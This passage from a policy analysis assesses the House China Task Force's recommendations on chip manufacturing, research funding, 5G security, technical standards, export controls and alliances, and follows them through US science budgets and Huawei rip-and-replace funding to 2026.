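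The task force reported in its supply chain chapter that factories outside the United States made nearly 90 percent of the world's chips, although American companies led in design. Under Made in China 2025, China aimed to produce 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025.

The task force asked Congress to pass parts of H.R. 7178, the CHIPS for America Act, including the versions of its provisions in the House and Senate defense bills. These provisions would have expanded federal chip research and created Commerce Department grants for companies that built advanced chip factories in the United States. The task force also wanted new tax incentives for chip production, and direct and indirect federal investment in assembling electronics for defense and critical infrastructure.

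The 90 percent figure is evidence that the United States depended on foreign chip factories in general, not on Chinese ones in particular. Many of the world's chip factories were in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. The task force partly accounted for this by encouraging investment "with trusted partners and allies" as well as at home. It listed China's production targets but did not report how close China had come to meeting them.

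These grants also conflicted most clearly with the task force's criticism of state-directed industry, because the government would choose one sector and pay companies to build in it. Supporters could answer that a factory takes years to build, so a country can't wait for a crisis to start one. Kenneth Rapoza, an analyst at the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for domestic manufacturing, welcomed the report because it shared the group's aim of bringing critical supply chains back to the United States.

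The task force preferred to support companies' research through tax breaks. US law then let businesses deduct research costs in the year they paid them, but from 2022 they would have to spread the deduction over five years. H.R. 4549, the American Innovation and Competitiveness Act, would have cancelled the change. A profitable company that spends $1 million on research and pays the 21 percent corporate rate saves $210,000 in tax that year if it can deduct the full amount immediately, but only $42,000 if it spreads the deduction evenly over five years. The total saving is the same, but a young company short of cash may not be able to wait for it.

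The task force praised the 2017 tax law for cutting the corporate rate and speeding up deductions for equipment, but did not mention that the law had also scheduled less generous tax treatment of research. It also endorsed two bills. H.R. 7766 would have doubled the research tax credit and let small businesses use more of it against payroll taxes, and H.R. 6802 would have made the faster equipment deductions permanent.

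Tax breaks suited the gap in total spending better than basic research grants did, since business was the largest funder of American research and most Chinese money went to development. But tax breaks give the government less control over the research it supports. A company can claim a credit for work it would have done anyway, and the task force did not estimate how much new research its proposals would produce or how much revenue they would cost.

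### Science budgets in 2026 and 2027

Congress did not pass H.R. 5685 in 2020. Lucas reintroduced it in the next Congress, again aiming to double research at the four agencies, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Science Committee Republicans Re-Up Research Doubling Bill*.

By 2026 Congress was mainly trying to prevent cuts. The second Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half for that fiscal year. Congress refused and provided $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*. Zhang (2026) pointed out in *Congress Set to Finalize Science Budgets Rejecting Trump Cuts* that the agreement had support from both parties but still slightly reduced funding for NSF and several other agencies. The Energy Department's Office of Science received an increase of almost 2 percent, to $8.4 billion.

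NSF's 2026 budget was about two-thirds of the $13 billion that AERA had associated with the doubling bill. The budget would need to grow by more than 10 percent a year for four years to reach that figure by 2030, but it has recently been shrinking. A coalition of science groups asked Congress to give NSF $9.9 billion for 2027, which the coalition said would only restore the 2023 level.

The administration's 2027 request would cut NSF by 55 percent, to roughly $3.9 billion. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) still lists AI and quantum information science among the agency's main investments, and it includes a spending plan under the CHIPS and Science Act. But the administration asked for $9.5 billion for the Office of Science, about 13 percent more than in 2026, according to the newsletter *Appropriations Update*.

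House Republicans proposed an amount between the request and existing spending. Their bill gives NSF $7 billion, a cut of 20 percent, and the House Appropriations Committee approved it 32 to 28 along party lines, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. Tom Cole, the Oklahoma Republican who chairs the committee, said the bill "right-sizes government", Scientific American reported. In 2020 the China Task Force, whose members were chosen by the House Republican leader, had called for doubling basic research at NSF, arguing that China was catching up. Concern about China remained in 2026, but it no longer persuaded the party's House appropriators to spend more on NSF.

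Senate Republican appropriators proposed more money in a draft released on November 12, 2026, with $8.8 billion for NSF and $1.1 billion for NIST. They justified it partly by the need to stay at the forefront of AI and quantum science. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) described the proposed increase for NSF as modest. The two chambers have until December 11, when temporary funding runs out, to settle a difference of $1.8 billion.

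## How did it want to secure 5G, shape technical standards and work with allies?

The China Task Force wanted to keep Chinese suppliers out of 5G networks, strengthen American companies in the organizations that write technical standards, and coordinate both efforts with other democracies. It also sought quick agreements with allies to keep chipmaking equipment out of China. Congress paid carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, though most of the money came years late. It also ordered the standards study that the task force had endorsed. The proposed group of ten democracies never formed. The United States reached an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

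### The case against Huawei and ZTE

A company that supplies and updates a mobile network's equipment may be able to copy traffic or shut the network down. The China Task Force based its case against Huawei mainly on a 2017 Chinese law that requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. It inferred that Huawei would have to hand over data if Beijing asked. It added that US intelligence agencies had warned about Chinese suppliers for more than a decade, while Huawei sold equipment to American carriers at low prices.

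This argument is about what Beijing could make Huawei do. The technology chapter cited no case in which Huawei had passed American data to the Chinese government. A British oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software in 2019, but British officials did not blame them on Chinese state interference. Caution was still justified because a carrier can't fully inspect software that changes with every update.

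But removing the equipment addresses only part of the danger. In 2024 US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into several American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, whose networks did not rely on Huawei.

The government had already acted against Huawei and ZTE by September 2020. In May 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that can receive specified exports only under a license. It added 38 more Huawei affiliates in 2020. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) designated both companies as national security threats. The task force mostly asked agencies to fully enforce these measures and a 2018 ban on federal purchases of the companies' equipment. It also endorsed the NETWORKS Act, which would have imposed sanctions on Chinese telecommunications companies that engaged in espionage.

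Democrats had similar concerns. In a report, the Democratic minority on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee warned that China could use networks it built in developing countries to spy on or pressure other governments, according to Wiley's *Tech, ICT, and 5G Will Stay Under Bipartisan Scrutiny in the Senate*.

### What it cost to replace the equipment

The task force did not say how much money carriers would need under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020. Carriers with up to ten million customers could apply, and the FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, so the first appropriation covered about 38 percent of that amount. Telecompetitor's *SI Wireless Again Scolds FCC for Lack of Rip-and-Replace Reimbursement* reports that SI Wireless, a small carrier in Tennessee and Kentucky, used its official progress updates to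 criticize the FCC over the shortfall.

In December 2024, Congress allowed the FCC to borrow the other $3.08 billion. The agency repaid the loan after a June 2026 radio spectrum auction drew $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

Most carriers in the program had until May 8, 2026 to finish. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) counted 53 of 126 projects as complete in June. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) noted that this was up from 13 in December 2025. Most of the remaining carriers received extensions after blaming delays on the early shortage of money, scarce workers, slow deliveries and bad weather. One larger company, Level 3, received less than 30 percent of its approved costs and has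 until May 2027.

By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than the original appropriation. The additional money may still have been necessary, because the FCC had funded only part of each carrier's estimated costs, and a small company could not safely start replacing a network without knowing how it would pay for the rest.

### Open networks, spectrum and permits

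The task force also wanted to create alternatives to Huawei. A radio access network consists of the antennas, radios and computers that connect phones to a carrier. Carriers have usually bought the whole system from one supplier because different companies' parts did not work together. Open radio access networks use published interfaces, so a carrier can combine one company's radios with another's software. This approach appealed to American policymakers because the United States had no leading maker of complete systems but had many strong software and chip companies.

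The task force endorsed the USA Telecommunications Act, H.R. 6624, to promote these networks. Congress included a version in the FY2021 NDAA but did not fund it until 2022, when it provided $1.5 billion through the CHIPS and Science Act.

Open interfaces don't guarantee a variety of suppliers. When AT&T chose open-capable equipment in 2023, it gave a contract worth up to $14 billion to a single company, Ericsson of Sweden. AT&T can add other suppliers later, but a carrier that mixes equipment must make the parts work together and find out which one is at fault when something breaks.

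The chapter's requests on spectrum and permits had less to do with China. The task force wanted federal agencies to release or share more of their radio frequencies, and it listed more than two dozen bills to speed up permits for towers and cables. It argued that faster construction would promote a market for equipment "not made in China", but faster permits help carriers whichever equipment they buy. The bans and replacement money did more to determine which suppliers carriers used.

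The FCC auctioned the 100 megahertz of spectrum that the task force had highlighted, raising about $22 billion by early 2022. Congress let the FCC's general authority to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and did not restore it until July 2025. Congress also passed no general overhaul of permits in the session when the task force reported.

### Who writes the standards for 5G?

A technical standard is an agreed specification for something, such as how a phone and a tower encode a signal. Companies send engineers to a standards body to propose designs, and the members negotiate until they can accept one. If the standard uses a patented invention, other manufacturers need a license from the patent's owner, who usually promises to offer fair terms. The company behind the design also gets a head start, because its engineers already know how to build it.

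The detailed specifications for 5G come from 3GPP, a partnership of seven standards organizations in the United States, Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and India. Companies join through one of these organizations and try to reach consensus. If they have to vote, a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast. A government can press its companies to vote together, but it can't cast a national vote.

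The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose full members are governments, though companies and universities also take part. It coordinates the use of radio spectrum and set performance targets for 5G. In late 2020, it accepted 3GPP's technology as meeting those targets.

The task force wrote that the ITU was "working to set global 5G standards" and that China had focused on it by placing a Chinese national at its head. This exaggerated the ITU's role. Member states had elected its secretary-general, Houlin Zhao, and he did not write the specifications that phone makers follow. In 2022, an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, won the election to succeed him.

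The task force could have made a stronger argument about 3GPP, where Huawei was one of the most active contributors. Huawei also led many counts of patents declared essential to 5G, though those counts are imperfect because companies declare their own patents and nobody checks most declarations.

### The standards study

The task force asked Congress to have NIST commission an independent study of China's influence on standards for emerging technologies. The proposal was already in the House defense bill, and Senators Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Catherine Cortez Masto (D-Nev.) also had a bill for such a study, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Bill by Sens. Portman and Cortez Masto calls for NIST study*. Congress required the study in the final defense bill, the FY2021 NDAA. NIST awarded the contract to Makwa Global without competition in June 2021, according to the Office of Rep. Posey's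 *NIST Standards Letter*. Makwa gave the work to a research center at Exovera, a subsidiary of a defense contractor.

Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022) measured China's role in the ITU and in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers nearly all kinds of products and processes. In ISO, a secretariat manages a technical committee or subcommittee, and a convenor leads a working group.

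| Measure | China, 2012 | China, 2021 or 2022 | US, 2012 | US, 2021 or 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU members | 16 | 106 | 114 | 118 |
| Submissions to ITU study groups | 448 | 1,055 | About 150 to 250 | About 150 to 250 |
| ISO secretariats | 51 | 76 | 119 | 92 |
| ISO convenors | 75 | 226 | 534 | 421 |

Chinese organizations sponsored or co-sponsored 53 percent of the submissions to the ITU's standards study groups in 2021. Between 2017 and 2021, they had a rapporteur or associate rapporteur, who guides the detailed work, on 56 of 81 topics. But China's representation was highest in roles with no limit on places, and it held only one of the 11 study group chairs in the next period. Much of its growth in the ITU's standards arm came from universities and associate members, which pay lower fees.

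The figures measure activity better than influence. Local governments in China pay companies to take part in standards work, which encourages more proposals, and some officials urged contributors to split a submission into several. Foreign experts complained that many Chinese proposals were poor and solved no real problem. On one topic, the transport networks behind 5G, China made 374 submissions over a decade and the United States made 134. Yet both of the topic's rapporteurs were American, and 31 of its 70 work items had American editors, while 14 had Chinese ones.

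China had more success when it started early. In 2013 it proposed that ISO and its partner body study smart cities. It led the study group, then supplied every convenor and secretary of the working group that followed. In the ITU, Chinese editors led work on the measures for judging smart cities, which can influence what cities buy and how they handle data. Chinese authors often wrote the first definitions and roadmaps in a field, and later standards build on these, so a single roadmap may matter more than dozens of minor submissions.

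Exovera's study has a serious gap on 5G because it did not measure influence in 3GPP. It found that China was dominant in the ITU's 5G work, which is a narrower claim than dominance over 5G standards. ISO publishes too little about authorship to show who wrote most of its standards. Exovera recommended making additional funding for standards bodies depend on publishing that information. It also proposed holding more meetings in the United States and helping small companies pay to attend.

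Witnesses at a 2022 House hearing, including Cisco's chief technology officer, defended the American system, in which companies lead and the government advises. They warned against trying to block China, AIP reported. Their employers benefit from that system, but a Western attempt to exclude Chinese companies could lead China to develop separate standards, and manufacturers would then have to build different products for different markets.

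The task force also endorsed two bills to strengthen American participation in international standards bodies, H.R. 4500 and H.R. 3763, which the House had passed in January 2020. Neither became law on its own in that Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021) notes that the FY2021 NDAA instead gave the State Department, the Commerce Department and the FCC a related task.

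### How export controls got in the way of standards

When the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it created a problem for American engineers who attended meetings with Huawei staff. Sharing information can count as an export under US rules, so an engineer who explained an unpublished design at such a meeting would need a license if the rules covered that information. If the engineer stayed silent, Huawei could promote its own design without an American alternative.

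The Commerce Department first issued a temporary license for 5G standards work. In June 2020 it adopted a longer-lasting rule, which technology and telecommunications companies had sought, according to Wiley's *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020). The rule let companies share certain technology with Huawei, without a license, to help develop or revise a standard. *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the rule covered only widely available technology and items that the government controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons.

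The task force praised the rule for ensuring that action against Chinese companies did not keep American companies out of standards work. The task force took some of its wording from the Commerce Department, including a reference to Huawei's "pervasive participation" in standards bodies. Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies to Huawei* quotes that phrase from the department's statement.

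The praise was premature because the exception applied only to Huawei and its affiliates, while other members of standards bodies were also on the Entity List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) later acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information because of those other members. Standards bodies also began to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

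In September 2022, Commerce extended the exception to many other listed organizations and to some software. But since the 2020 rule, it had listed more than 400 organizations under provisions that the expanded exception did not cover. Commerce broadened the exception again in July 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that losing American leadership in standards was a far greater security risk than releasing low-level technology at these meetings.

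The task force correctly saw that the two policies could conflict. But it also proposed adding every company on a Pentagon list of Chinese military-linked firms to the Entity List. Without a broader exception for standards work, that would have made the conflict worse.

### The D-10 and the alliances that followed

The task force wanted the United States to help form a D-10, a group of ten democracies made up of the G7, South Korea, India and Australia. Its members would develop alternatives to Chinese 5G equipment, secure supply chains and pool their technical expertise. Boris Johnson's government had promoted the idea in May 2020, while under pressure to remove Huawei from British networks. American officials and scholars had discussed a D-10 for years before that, usually with the European Union in India's place.

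The British version had an odd membership for a 5G alliance, because the main European alternatives to Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, were based in Sweden and Finland, which were not among the ten. Some G7 governments also reportedly disliked enlarging their group or turning it into an alliance against China. Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, so it no longer needed a new group to make that choice. Johnson invited Australia, India and South Korea, along with South Africa, to the 2021 G7 summit in Cornwall, but only as guests.

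The Biden administration preferred smaller or more specialized groups. In 2021 the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) set up a working group on emerging technology. The four countries later supported an open radio network in the Pacific island nation of Palau, a small version of what the task force had wanted from the D-10. The Quad's foreign ministers met twice in 2025, but the leaders' summit due in India did not take place that year, amid a tariff dispute between India and the United States.

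The US-EU Trade and Technology Council also began in 2021, with working groups on standards, secure networks and export controls. It kept officials in regular contact and helped them coordinate export controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The council's sixth ministerial meeting, in April 2024, was the last under Biden. The second Trump administration dealt with the EU mainly through direct trade negotiations.

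In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for AI and chips. Its early members included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Singapore, and the United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined soon afterward. The United States was now choosing technology partners more for their place in the supply chain or their money than for their democratic institutions.

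### Agreements on chipmaking equipment

In its economics chapter, the task force proposed narrower cooperation. It endorsed H.R. 8329, which would have directed the administration to seek "swift, agile agreements" on export controls with allies that had critical technologies, including chipmaking equipment.

The United States already belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which more than 40 countries coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a change. Each country also makes its own licensing decisions. The China Task Force argued that the United States could restrict a technology while companies in another member country continued to sell it.

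Chipmaking equipment suited an agreement among a few countries because a handful of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominated the market. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government had already kept those machines from China under American pressure, but ASML could still sell China older models.

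Congress did not pass H.R. 8329. The Biden administration took a similar approach, but it acted alone first. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to adopt their own controls, which took effect that summer and fall. In October 2023 the United States tightened its chip rules after Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the original limits.

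This sequence supports the task force's view that three governments can move faster than forty. It does not show that the task force caused the policy, since the NSCAI had also recommended coordinating equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese. The delay between the American and allied rules let Chinese factories buy large amounts of equipment before the allied controls began, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese company SMIC had made on older machines.

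Supporters of the controls argue that advanced AI requires enormous numbers of chips and that China can't yet make enough good ones. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in 2024 that its main problem was restrictions on chips rather than money. Opponents reply that the controls cost American companies revenue they could spend on research and give Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Smugglers also get around the controls, and China has retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that other countries need.

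Both sides can point to real effects. The case for controls is stronger for chipmaking equipment than for chips, because chips are far easier to smuggle than a machine the size of a bus, which also needs parts and service from its manufacturer. Equipment controls work only if the other supplier countries cooperate, which was the task force's main point.

The second Trump administration has been less strict about chip exports than the task force. The task force wanted the government to presume that China's military would obtain any dual-use item exported to the country. In January 2026 the Commerce Department ended its default of refusing licenses to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China and began to review applications case by case. The change did not lift the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment.
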